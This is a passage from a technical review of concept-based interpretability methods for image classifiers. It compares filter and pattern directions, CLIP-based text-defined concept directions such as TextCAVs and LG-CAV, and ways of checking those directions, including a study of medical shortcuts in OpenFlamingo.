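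A brain-connectivity study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026), gives a simple example with two measurements. The first is the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. Their sum predicts the quantity perfectly, so the filter is (1, 1), even though the second measurement is unrelated to the quantity. If a classifier's logit depended only on the second measurement, the filter would give a sensitivity of 1, while the pattern, (1, 0), would correctly give 0.

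The remedy of Haufe and colleagues is to convert the filter into a pattern. For a filter w whose score is ŝ = w · f, the formula, as stated in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which used it to find the brain areas behind a speech decoder's output, amounts to

pattern = C_f w / var(ŝ)

In the snow example, C_f has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 0.8), as before.

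Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept activation vectors. The usual example-based method predicts the concept label from the features, so it produces a filter. They instead predict the features from the label, which for yes-or-no labels means taking the difference between the mean features of the two image sets. Each feature's value in the result doesn't depend on the scale of the other features, whereas multiplying a feature by 1,000 makes its weight in an unregularised filter 1,000 times smaller.

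To compare the two kinds of direction, the pattern and the filter, with true directions, the researchers inserted concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. The true direction for an image is the difference between its features with and without the concept. On three datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity to the true directions than the filter did. The filter was better at identifying which images contained the concept.

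The difference also affected sensitivity scores. Pahde and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic birds in which a single part, such as the beak or wings, determined the species and the other parts were random. A sound method should show that each class depends strongly on its defining part. Pattern directions gave the strongest possible TCAV result for all three networks tested, while filter directions did so only for the ResNet-18.

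Patterns did better in these experiments, but the results are weaker evidence for concepts that naturally occur together. In the bird images, the other parts vary at random, so averaging over many images removes them. Snow and a bluish tint tend to occur together, so averaging keeps the tint in the snow direction. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. Their directions also came from reliable labels, while a text-defined direction is based on CLIP's scores and inherits their errors.

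In TextCAVs, the matrix H describes how the target model's features change when CLIP's vector moves along t and the rest of that vector stays the same. If CLIP in the example also recorded the tint, as a second entry, h would copy both values unchanged. The text vector for "snow", now (1, 0), would become (1, 0) in the target model, and the class that uses only the tint would have a sensitivity of 0. The map h therefore adds correlated features only when CLIP doesn't represent them separately, and analysts usually don't know which features those are. Ht is the pattern of the concept's score only in special cases, for example when the entries of CLIP's image vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

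An analyst can compute the pattern of the score itself from the images as cov(f, s)/var(s), without using h. Given W, the filter takes no extra computation, so it makes sense to report both sensitivities. If only the pattern sensitivity is high, the classifier may be relying on something that accompanies the concept. If only the filter sensitivity is high, the filter may contain features that only cancel noise.

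### The offset that all concepts share

An affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant, is designed to carry points from one space to another. A direction is a difference between two points, and the constant cancels when one subtracts them:

h(t₁) − h(t₂) = (Ht₁ + b_h) − (Ht₂ + b_h) = H(t₁ − t₂)

TextCAVs, however, uses the single mapped point h(t) as its concept direction. To see what this includes, write the text vector as t_c = μ_txt + d_c, the mean text vector plus the part specific to the concept. A least-squares fit with a constant sends the mean image vector μ_img to the mean feature vector μ_f, so

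h(t_c) = μ_f + H(μ_txt − μ_img) + H d_c

Only the last term depends on the concept. The first comes from the constant in h, and the second is the modality gap mapped into the target model. Leaving the constant out of h doesn't solve the problem, because every concept then shares the vector Hμ_txt. The gap term is also unreliable, because h was fitted to image vectors, which may vary very little in the direction that separates images from texts.

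If o is the part shared by all the concept directions, the sensitivity of class k to concept c is w_k · o + w_k · H d_c. For example, if w_k · o is −0.2 and w_k · H d_c is 0.3 for "stripes", 0.1 for "grass" and −0.2 for "water", the reported sensitivities are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. Grass now appears to count against the class. If w_k · o were +0.4 instead, all three concepts would appear to support it. The shared term therefore preserves the ranking of concepts within a class but can change the sign of a sensitivity. It can also distort comparisons of one concept across two classes, because w_k · o differs between classes.

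The shared part can even change the ranking of concepts if the analyst first scales each direction to length 1. For example, suppose a class has gradient (1, 0), the shared part is (1, 0), and two concepts have specific parts (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6). Before scaling, the second concept has the higher sensitivity, 1.8 against 1.2. It would also rank higher after scaling if there were no shared part, with 0.80 against 0.71. But scaling the full vectors, (1.2, 0.2) and (1.8, 0.6), puts the first concept ahead, with 0.99 against 0.95.

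Filter directions have a milder version of this problem. The constant b affects the scores but not Wᵀt, so only the mean text vector adds a shared part, Wᵀμ_txt. Subtracting the mean text vector before mapping and applying only the matrix solves the problem in both cases, giving the directions Hd_c and Wᵀd_c. A sensitivity of 0 then means that the class responds to the concept as it does to the average of the texts used for μ_txt, so the signs still depend somewhat on which texts were used.

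### Which layer to map

Nicolson and colleagues use only the last layer before the logits, where the gradient is the same for every image, and leave other layers to future work. That layer may not suit every concept. Pahde and colleagues note that networks tend to represent simple concepts, such as colours and edges, in early layers and more abstract ones, such as a band-aid on the skin, closer to the output.

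Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, use every convolutional layer rather than choosing one. They average each channel over the image, join the averages from all layers into one vector, and train a small non-linear network to map it to the vision-language model's image vector. To evaluate the method, they locate concepts in Broden images with a ResNet-50 and count how often the predicted region matches the labelled one closely enough.

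Using several layers instead of only the last raised this share from 23.4% to 24.7% with CLIP and from 27.4% to 29.5% with SigLIP. Switching from CLIP to SigLIP therefore helped more than adding layers. Colour was the method's weakest category, at 11.4% with CLIP, although early layers ought to help most with colour. A rival method that links each concept to single channels reached 27.0%. These results give little reason to expect large gains from a multi-layer map, though they concern where a concept appears in an image, not how strongly a class depends on it.

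The last layer is therefore a reasonable default. If a colour or texture matters, the per-concept R² described above shows whether that layer still represents it linearly. If the value is low, results for that concept need caution, but the classifier may still have used the concept earlier in the network. Fitting a new map at an earlier layer would test this.

### A map that avoids CLIP

All these maps define a concept by CLIP's vectors. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), object that mapping a classifier's features into CLIP's space in practice explains CLIP and not the classifier. The mapping can also introduce CLIP's quirks, such as its tendency to be misled by writing in an image. The objection applies most clearly when the analyst discards the classifier's head and compares the mapped features with text, as Moayeri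 and colleagues do. TextCAVs keeps the head and uses its gradient, so although CLIP determines what "striped" means, the classifier still determines how a class score responds to it.

The alternative that Sammani and colleagues propose, TextUnlock, replaces CLIP with a sentence encoder, a model that only handles text. They encode "an image of a {class}" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and train a small non-linear network to map the classifier's features into the sentence encoder's space. If u_k is the text vector for class k and f̃ is the mapped feature vector, both scaled to length 1, the new class probabilities are

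q_k = exp(f̃ · u_k) / Σ_j exp(f̃ · u_j)

Training minimises −Σ_k o_k log q_k, where o_k is the probability that the original classifier gives to class k. The network learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes, without any labels. Accuracy fell by an average of about 0.2 percentage points across 40 classifiers, and from 76.13% to 75.80% for a ResNet-50.

After training, the analyst can compare f̃ with the vector of any word. But the training involves only class names, and nothing in it depends on which images show stripes. If "stripes" scores highly for a zebra photograph, the classifier may have detected stripes, or it may have detected a zebra, which the sentence encoder places near "stripes". For pictures of dumbbells, one of the top concepts was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues attribute this to the many arms in ImageNet's dumbbell photographs, but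 the words alone could produce the same association.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this risk by training a linear map to match images with CLIP's text vectors for their ImageNet class names, instead of reproducing CLIP's image vectors. This map's accuracy was about 5% higher than the usual regression's on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11% lower on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures, colours and shapes. Training on class names lets the map discard whatever doesn't distinguish the classes. TextUnlock may lose less because it uses the classifier's full probabilities, which contain more information than single labels.

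Sammani and colleagues also built concept bottleneck models from the mapped features, using 20,000 common English words as concepts. A ResNet-50 reached 73.9% on ImageNet, slightly more than the best bottleneck they compared that uses CLIP's version of the same network (72.9%). With the word vectors as the rows of a matrix C and the class vectors as the rows of U, the bottleneck's class scores are

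f̃ Cᵀ C Uᵀ

They point out that if CᵀC is the identity matrix, this is the mapped classifier without a bottleneck. The accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because 20,000 random vectors spread evenly over all directions would also make CᵀC close to a multiple of the identity. The same problem applies to the random-direction bottlenecks of Schmalwasser and colleagues.

Image captioning provides better evidence, since the COCO photographs contain several objects and some categories that ImageNet lacks. With a ResNet-50, their captions scored 15.9 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, while ZeroCap, the CLIP-based method they adapted, scored 14.6. ZeroCap scored higher on BLEU-4, which counts matching word sequences, by 2.6 to 1.4. The mapped features therefore seem to carry some information beyond the class names, but these results don't show that the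 score for a particular concept is right.

TextUnlock also doesn't give a single direction for each concept across the whole model, because its map is non-linear and the gradient of f̃ · c for a word vector c changes from image to image. Moayeri and colleagues had suggested, as future work, a linear version that would need no images. It would find a matrix W for which CLIP's text vectors for the class names, multiplied by W, equal the classifier's existing weights. This would keep the classifier's behaviour and give a fixed filter direction Wᵀt for every text t, but W would still be learned only from class names.

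## Training a direction on a vision-language model's scores

A second way to carry a concept into the target model is to train a vector in that model to reproduce the vision-language model's scores for the concept on a set of unlabelled images, known as probe images. Both models then produce a single number for each image, so the method needs no map between their spaces, even though their vectors have different lengths and unrelated entries.

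Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this idea to build bottlenecks for ordinary classifiers. For each concept, they have a list of CLIP's scores p on the training images and a list of scores q from the vector they are training. They standardise both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and maximise the cosine similarity between the results:

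Σᵢ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Without the cubes, this would be the ordinary correlation coefficient. With them, an image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 729 to the sum in the numerator instead of 9, while an image one standard deviation above adds 1 either way. The fit therefore depends mostly on the images with the most extreme scores. After the fit, Oikarinen and colleagues drop every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45. This removes concepts that the target model's features can't reproduce, but it can't detect a concept that CLIP scores wrongly.

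The same kind of scoring works for video. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025), a language model lists objects and scenes for each action, and a vision-language encoder scores every training video for them.

### How LG-CAV trains a direction

LG-CAV trains a separate vector v for each concept. If f(x) is the target model's feature vector for image x, and s(x) is the cosine similarity between CLIP's image vector and the text vector, Huang and colleagues start from the loss

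L(v) = (1/N) Σ_x [cos(v, f(x)) − s(x)]²

over N probe images. Both models stay fixed, and only v changes during training.

The text vector is an average over about 30 templates in the style of the original CLIP paper, such as "a bright photo of the {}". Some of them, like "the origami {}", make little sense for a colour or texture.

For each concept, the researchers pick 1,000 probe images from ImageNet and from Broden images of other concepts. They take the 500 images that CLIP scores highest for the concept and the 500 it scores lowest. This gave better directions than picking images at random. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random set of 1,000 contains about one example, while ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain well over a thousand to choose from. Adding more probe images helped only up to a point.

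The top-scoring images include those whose scores CLIP most overestimates. Huang and colleagues don't subtract the mean text vector, so images whose vectors are close to text vectors in general may rank high for many unrelated concepts.

The loss above doesn't work well with CLIP's raw scores. In a ResNet, the final features are never negative, so the features of different images tend to point in broadly similar directions and have fairly high cosines with one another. In CLIP, the modality gap keeps the cosines between images and texts low. Suppose CLIP's scores for a concept have a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and a good direction in the target model has cosines that average 0.50. The squared error splits into two parts:

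L(v) = (mean of cosines − mean of scores)² + variance of (cosine − score)

For the good direction, the first part alone is 0.28² = 0.078. A vector that had a cosine of 0.22 with every image would be useless for telling the images apart, but its loss would be only 0.06² = 0.0036. Minimizing the raw loss would therefore favor that vector over the good direction.

Gaussian alignment fixes this by moving CLIP's scores to the range expected in the target model:

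s̃(x) = μ_T + σ_T · (s(x) − μ_V) / σ_V

Here μ_V and σ_V are the mean and standard deviation of CLIP's scores. Huang and colleagues must estimate the corresponding values for the target model, μ_T and σ_T, because the direction doesn't exist yet. They compute them from the cosines between the target model's features for every pair of probe images, using each image's features in place of the direction.

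Suppose CLIP scores half the probe images at 0.28 and the other half at 0.16, which gives μ_V = 0.22 and σ_V = 0.06. If μ_T is 0.50 and σ_T is 0.10, the new scores are 0.60 and 0.40.

The method gets its name because both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve. Scores from a set of extreme images, like the one in the example, don't, but the formula only shifts and rescales the scores, so it still preserves their order and relative spacing. The weak point is the estimate, since a concept direction need not have the same cosines with images as another image would. The loss of Oikarinen and colleagues avoids this problem because it ignores the mean and spread of both sets of scores. Still, the alignment clearly matters for LG-CAV, which did worse without it than the ordinary example-based method did.

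The last step gives some probe images more weight than others. For each probe image, the researchers compute its cosine with every image in a set labelled as showing the concept, again using the target model's features. If d(x) is the standard deviation of these cosines, the weight is

ω(x) = N · exp(−d(x)) / Σ_x′ exp(−d(x′))

and the final loss is

L(v) = (1/N) Σ_x ω(x) [cos(v, f(x)) − s̃(x)]²

The idea is that a probe image represents the concept more reliably if it is about equally similar to all the examples. With just two probe images and deviations of 0.05 and 0.15, the weights would be 1.05 and 0.95. Cosines between non-negative features lie between 0 and 1, so the deviation d is at most about 0.5, and no image can count more than about 1.7 times as much as another. Huang and colleagues report that this step improved the directions for all nine networks they tested, which is surprising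 for such a mild change.

### Which results are free of labels

Huang and colleagues present LG-CAV as a way to train directions without labelled data, but most of their evidence comes from experiments with labels. The reweighting step needs images that show the concept, and the main experiments on direction quality also add the usual classification loss on 10 positive and 10 negative images per concept. These experiments therefore test whether CLIP's scores improve a direction when labelled images are scarce. They don't show how well the method works without any.

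Only the experiments on model correction omit both the reweighting and the classification loss. For some of the directions in those experiments, Huang and colleagues took the 50 test images that CLIP matched best with the concept and counted how many were among the 100 images with the highest cosine similarity to the trained direction. The average share ranged from 73% to 86% across the nine networks, compared with about 5% for random directions. The trained directions reproduce CLIP's ranking fairly well on new images, but the test can't show whether that ranking was right.

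### Using the directions to correct a classifier

Model correction retrains the classifier's final layer so that each class depends more on a related concept. For each class, Huang and colleagues train a direction for one such concept and compute its cosine with the features of each of the class's training images. They turn the cosines into image weights with the same exponential formula as before, but without the minus sign, and retrain the final layer for 20 passes. An image with a cosine of 0.75 counts 1.35 times as much as one with 0.45. The procedure needs class labels but no concept labels.

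For 40 random ImageNet classes, the researchers wrote the concepts by hand from Wikipedia, such as "a cat animal with orange, gold, and red stripes" for the tiger cat. Accuracy rose by up to 0.91 percentage points, or about 18 of the subset's 2,000 test images.

Writing descriptions for all 1,000 classes would have taken too long, so for each class they found the class that the model most often confused it with and used the text "a photo of class k, not k′". On the full ImageNet, accuracy rose for all nine networks, by an average of 0.39 points. The gains ranged from 0.22 points for VGG-19 to 0.68 for DenseNet-169 (from 75.60% to 76.28%). A ResNet-50 improved from 76.13% to 76.47%. Repeated runs of four of the networks varied by only 0.02 to 0.04 points, so variation between runs does not explain the gains, though they are small.

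It is less clear that the concepts caused the gains. Moayeri and colleagues found that "not" often has little effect on CLIP's text vector, so "a photo of a tiger cat, not a tabby cat" may be close to a description of both cats. The comparison also lacks a run that retrains the final layer with equal weights. The closest run trains the final layer to imitate CLIP's predictions, and it gained 0.17 points on average.

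Huang and colleagues say the correction reduces the model's reliance on irrelevant concepts. Accuracy on ordinary test images is weak evidence for this, because a shortcut that works on the training images usually works on similar test images too. They also show heat maps for a few corrected images, in which the model attends more to the object. A stronger test would use images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class.

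### Visual concept ranking

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* applies this approach to OpenFlamingo, a family of models that take images and text and produce text. To find unexpected shortcuts, the researchers tested up to 20,000 common English words along with lists of medical terms.

They give the model a prompt with an image, such as one asking whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant, and record the activations of one layer at the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word). OpenCLIP scores the same images for every concept. If the rows of A are the activations for the probe images and y holds the scores for one concept, the direction is

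w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

scaled to length 1. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. The penalty is necessary because there are thousands of activations and only a few hundred probe images, so infinitely many vectors would fit the scores equally well. To rank the concepts, the researchers take the directional derivative of the log-probability of the answer "malignant" and average it over the images.

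The significance test repeats the procedure on resampled sets of probe images and keeps the concepts whose average derivative differs significantly from zero, after a strict correction for the number of concepts. This mainly tests stability, because an analyst can always add resampled runs until almost any concept with a small but consistent derivative becomes significant. The size of the derivative is therefore more informative than the p-value.

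To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on computer-generated images with known features, such as squares and circles. They varied how strongly each feature predicted the label and measured its true effect by comparing the model's answers on images with and without it. Across 800 measurements, the correlation between the method's scores and the true effects was 0.53. It exceeded 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the other two pairs, left/right and top/bottom, and it's unclear whether OpenCLIP's scores or the regression caused the failure.

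For two of the successful pairs, the expected words were not significant, so the researchers switched to top-ranked words, such as "loops" for empty shapes and "spots" for filled ones. Choosing the words after seeing the results probably inflates the correlations for these pairs.

A second experiment tested whether the probe images can mislead visual concept ranking. During training, one feature appeared in 10% of the images labelled positive and 90% of those labelled negative, so the model learned to count it against a positive answer. In the probe images, the same feature appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. Visual concept ranking correctly gave the feature a negative effect in 92% of 60 runs. A simpler method, which correlates OpenCLIP's scores with the model's answers, did so in only 18%.

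This result suggests that a filter direction is safer than a pattern direction when the probe images contain misleading correlations. The regression produces a filter direction. The simpler method resembles a pattern direction in that, with a linear head, its correlation has the same sign as the pattern sensitivity, so a pattern direction would probably have failed here, as the simpler method did. Pahde and colleagues got the opposite result with their synthetic birds, but the other parts of those birds varied at random.

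In the main medical test, which used skin lesions, adding example cases to the prompt made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for those with lighter skin. "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant". The images that scored highest for both concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. At least one of the two concepts was significant in every setting except lighter skin with example cases in the prompt.

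The researchers then drew purple dots on generated pictures of skin. As predicted, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" for darker skin whether or not the model was given example cases, but for lighter skin only when it was given none. The experiment shows that the model responds to ink, but because the pictures contained no lesions, it doesn't show how often ink changes a diagnosis.

For OpenFlamingo-4B, "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". Tests with generated images confirmed that the model gave lower probabilities for faces and scalps than for plain skin. On chest X-rays, "wiring" was one of the top concepts for "abnormal" and corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. This remains a hypothesis because it wasn't tested by editing X-rays.

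These examples also show that the words can't be taken literally. If the word list lacks "surgical ink", someone can still find the shortcut, but only by looking at the images matched to "tattoo".

### What training per concept adds, and what it costs

Visual concept ranking uses the same probe images for every concept, so its directions, before scaling, are the filter directions of a single map to OpenCLIP fitted with the same penalty. LG-CAV chooses different probe images for each concept, so its directions do not come from one shared map. An analyst could use hospital X-rays for "pacemaker" and everyday photographs for "striped", or leave out images on which CLIP is known to be unreliable.

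The scores can also come from a model that has no joint space. Some of the bottlenecks that Schmalwasser and colleagues examined get their labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes. A detector may suit small objects better than CLIP, which summarises the whole image in one vector. A direction trained on any model's scores will reproduce that model's consistent mistakes.

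Running both models on the images takes the most computation, but it has to happen only once. Oikarinen and colleagues took between a few minutes and 20 hours to build a bottleneck on one graphics card, mostly for this step. The remaining training took less than four hours even for ImageNet with 4,505 concepts, or at most about three seconds per concept. For each new concept, LG-CAV searches for probe images and makes ten passes over 1,000 stored feature vectors. Storing 2,048 features for every ImageNet training image takes about 10 gigabytes.

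When all concepts share the same probe images, extra concepts add almost no computing time. Visual concept ranking took 60 to 90 seconds for 328 images, and going from 500 to 20,000 concepts added 8 seconds. It therefore makes sense to screen a long list with shared images first, then train separate directions for the few concepts that matter, especially rare ones.

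## Checking a text-defined direction

A text encoder returns a vector for any string, so the methods above will produce a direction for "hboxpfschan" as readily as for "pacemaker". As with random directions, the accuracy of a bottleneck built on these directions won't show whether they represent meaningful concepts, so an analyst has to check the directions themselves. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear bottlenecks classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when their concepts were random strings like "hboxpfschan", and also when they were terms from Roman law.

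There are four common checks, and a direction can pass some of them and fail others.

| Check | What it requires | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separating labelled images | Labelled images that played no part in the fit | The scores follow the concept | Wrong sensitivities |
| Cosine similarity to an example-based direction | Enough labelled images to fit one | Text and images lead to similar vectors | Errors in the example images |
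| Zero-shot classification | Images with class labels | The text vectors can tell these classes apart | Problems with concepts that aren't classes |
| Agreement with the class weights | A list of concepts that should matter for each class | The direction and the classifier both match expectations | Unexpected shortcuts |

### Detecting a concept and pointing the right way

The most direct check is to score labelled images that were not used to fit the direction. The analyst chooses a threshold for the score, and concept accuracy is the share of these images that the direction then classifies correctly. For example-based directions, *Concept activation vectors* (2025) interprets this accuracy as the degree to which the network has encoded the concept.

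Low accuracy is harder to interpret with a text-defined direction, because the target model may not represent the concept or the text may have led to the wrong vector. To find out which, the analyst can fit an example-based direction on some of the labelled images and test it on the rest. If the example-based direction does much better than the text-defined one, the features contain the concept.

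A written description also doesn't include a score threshold for deciding whether an image has the concept, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be computed without one. It is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A concept direction can be close to the true one and still classify pictures poorly if its threshold is wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted directions on synthetic pictures of several objects that shared a concept, such as "striped", and tested them on pictures of single objects. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones but an accuracy of only 70%, probably because the thresholds did not suit the new pictures.

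The opposite can happen too. When the same researchers trained directions on correct labels with 25% random errors added, accuracy was 98%, but the average cosine similarity to the true directions was only 0.02. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose feature z₁ is 1 in images with the concept and −1 in images without it, while z₂ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true direction is (1, 0). Scoring images with (1, 50) instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which rarely changes the sign of the score, so the accuracy is still about 98%. But the cosine similarity to the true direction is

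1 / √(1² + 50²) = 0.02

The direction (1, 50) would give badly wrong sensitivities. For a class whose logit is z₁, the correct sensitivity is 1, but (1, 50), scaled to length 1, gives 0.02. For a class whose logit is z₂, the correct sensitivity is 0, but the scaled direction gives almost 1. A direction can therefore detect a concept well and still be unsuitable for computing directional derivatives.

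Cosine similarity gives z₂ as much weight as z₁, even though z₂ hardly varies. It therefore helps to also compute the correlation between the two directions' scores on a set of images, which is 0.89 in this example. A high correlation with a low cosine similarity means that the directions score images similarly but differ along features that barely vary.

### Text against twenty labelled images

Huang and colleagues compared text-defined and example-based directions in nine networks, using 468 concepts from Broden. For each concept, they trained on 10 images that showed it and 10 that didn't, then tested on the remaining images. Half of the images for each concept didn't show it, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table shows their results for four of the networks. Its last column measures agreement with the class weights, which the next part explains.

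| Direction | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, VGG-13 | Accuracy, ViT-B | Concept-to-class score, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example-based | 68.92% | 71.34% | 67.44% | 65.35% | 6.20 |
| Example-based, adversarial training | 72.62% | 73.24% | 68.69% | 67.83% | 10.11 |
| Text method of Moayeri and colleagues | 70.04% | 72.40% | 68.35% | 67.22% | 9.48 |
| LG-CAV without alignment | 67.23% | 67.52% | 65.99% | 63.16% | 4.72 |
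| LG-CAV with alignment | 74.89% | 74.19% | 69.63% | 68.99% | 16.72 |
| LG-CAV in full | 77.45% | 76.48% | 70.69% | 70.52% | 24.58 |

The full version of LG-CAV had the highest accuracy on all four networks. It beat the ordinary example-based direction by 8.5 percentage points on ResNet-18 but only 3.3 on VGG-13. Most of the improvement came from aligning CLIP's scores with the target model's range. The choice of vision-language model mattered less, although replacing CLIP with EVA-CLIP, a later variant, raised the accuracy on ResNet-18 to 79.90%.

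This comparison doesn't show that text is better than images in general. Twenty images is very few, and Huang and colleagues found that example-based directions improve with more images. LG-CAV also trained on those 20 images, so the comparison doesn't test text alone.

The training may have put the example-based direction at a further disadvantage. Every method made ten passes over its training data at the same learning rate, but LG-CAV also had 1,000 probe images to learn from. Ten passes over 20 images may not be enough to fit a classifier properly. Adversarial training, which uses only labelled images, beat the text method of Moayeri and colleagues on all four networks, which suggests that the example-based direction could have been better.

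That text method may also have been at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues describe it as mapping CLIP's vectors into the target model's space, which is less effective than mapping the target model's vectors into CLIP's space.

Even the best result in the table is wrong for more than one image in five. An analyst who cares about one concept, such as "pacemaker", also can't rely on an average that covers 468 others. The accuracy for a single concept is imprecise too. There were about 38 images per concept, which left roughly 28 positive and 28 negative images for testing, so each concept's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points.

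### Agreement with the class weights

A direction for "cat" should point roughly the same way as a classifier's weights for the various breeds of cat. Huang and colleagues measure this with what they call concept-to-class accuracy, although it is an average cosine similarity and not an accuracy:

(100/|D|) Σ_(c,k)∈D cos(v_c, ∇h_k)

Here D is a list of concept-class pairs that ought to be related, namely those whose names have a similarity above 0.6 as measured by a language model. On ResNet-18, the score was 6.20 for the example-based direction and 24.58 for the full LG-CAV, which correspond to average cosine similarities of 0.06 and 0.25. The share of related pairs with a positive directional derivative rose from 76% to 96%.

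This metric may favour text methods because it uses word similarity to decide which pairs count, and text encoders also tend to give similar words similar vectors. A text-defined direction for "cat" may therefore point towards classes with names similar to "cat", whether or not it captures what cats look like in the target model.

The probe images give the text-defined direction a similar advantage. Many of them come from ImageNet, so the images that CLIP scores highest for "cat" will mostly belong to cat classes. A direction trained on these images separates cat classes from the rest, much as the classifier's own weights do. The example-based direction doesn't get this advantage from its ten Broden images.

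A high score isn't always good either. If the list pairs "cat" with the class "tiger cat", a vector equal to the tiger cat weights would score 100, but it would represent tiger cats rather than cats in general. The metric also leaves out unrelated pairs, so it can't detect a direction that points towards too many classes. Subtracting the average cosine similarity for unrelated pairs would fix this.

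The results fit these concerns. On ResNet-18, replacing the example-based direction with the full LG-CAV raised concept accuracy by about an eighth but quadrupled the concept-to-class score. Some of the increase in the concept-to-class score surely reflects better directions, but concept accuracy is a safer measure of how much better they are.

Nicolson and colleagues relied on human judgement instead of word similarity. For a chest X-ray classifier, they ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by directional derivative and read the top 50 for each class. On average, 83% of these sentences related to the class, ranging from 100% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to only 56% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

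They suggest that the unrelated sentences may appear because the classifier uses unexpected features, the map between the two models is inaccurate, or the gradients are noisy. Any check against class weights is ambiguous in this way, because a poor result may mean either that the direction is wrong or that the classifier relies on a shortcut. It is better to test the direction on labelled images first, so that a surprising sensitivity can count as evidence about the classifier.

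### Which concepts carry over

Moayeri and colleagues tested their method by zero-shot classification, using text vectors as the classifier, as CLIP does. The target models did well on broad categories of ImageNet images. In a task with 17 classes, such as salamander, turtle and lizard, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with 6% for guessing. The test was favourable because both the target models and the map had been trained on ImageNet images.

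Digits were much harder. Most models did only slightly better than chance, though a ResNet trained to resist adversarial perturbations was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits. Recognising ImageNet objects rarely requires distinguishing a 3 from an 8, but CLIP also did poorly, so the target models may not be the only cause of the low accuracy.

The models did far better than chance on textures, shapes and colours. Most of them recognised colours better than CLIP did, but the colour test had only 11 images, each a patch of a single colour. One more correct answer raises the accuracy by 9 points, so the result is weak evidence that the models are good at colour.

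Moayeri and colleagues tested text-defined directions on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with labels for 28 attributes such as parts and colours. They scored each attribute by comparing its text vector with the mapped features of a ResNet-50. The average AUROC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Scores were nearly perfect for object parts and least reliable for colours.

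The two colour results are compatible because a patch has one colour and a photograph usually has many. In one case, a concept bottleneck built on these scores mistook a truck for a ship, partly because it picked up the attribute "blue" from the sky in the photograph.

An AUROC of 0.8 may also overstate how well a direction detects an attribute. Suppose 80% of the images in class A have wheels, compared with 20% in class B, and the classes are equally large. A score that is 1 for every image in A and 0 for every image in B knows nothing about wheels beyond the class. But an image with wheels is in A while an image without them is in B with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two are in the same class with probability 0.32. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

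0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80

Within either class, the AUROC would be 0.5. This could be a problem in RIVAL10, where the attributes are closely tied to the classes. A linear classifier that uses only the human attribute labels predicts the class with 94.5% accuracy. Comparing images within a class, such as striped cats with plain ones, is a harder and better test.

Text-defined directions work best for broad object categories and distinctive parts. They also seem to work for textures and simple shapes, but they mostly fail for digits. Directions for colours in real scenes need a separate check.

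### How closely text and image directions agree

It's hard to know what cosine similarity to expect between a text-defined direction and an example-based one, since even two sets of images of the same concept don't give identical directions. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* compared directions from real photographs with directions from generated pictures of the same 41 concepts. The average cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the image generator. With one of the generators, Flux, the similarity for individual concepts ranged from 0.16 for "cast iron" to more than 0.8 for concepts such as "guitarist".

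The same study found that directions from two separate subsets of a concept's images agree more closely as the subsets grow. This agreement can be used to estimate the highest similarity a text-defined direction could reach. If two halves of the labelled images give directions with a cosine similarity of r, and their errors are random and independent, each has a similarity of about √r to the direction that unlimited images would give. With r = 0.64, even a perfect text-defined direction would have a similarity of only about 0.8 to either one, so a measured similarity of 0.4 suggests a true value of about 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This can't correct for errors that both halves share, such as those caused by suits and ties in pictures of CEOs.

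The best recent evidence on agreement between text and images comes from models that generate both. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three such models in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of pictures edited to differ in the same way. They averaged the differences within the sentence pairs to get a text direction, and within the picture pairs to get an image direction.

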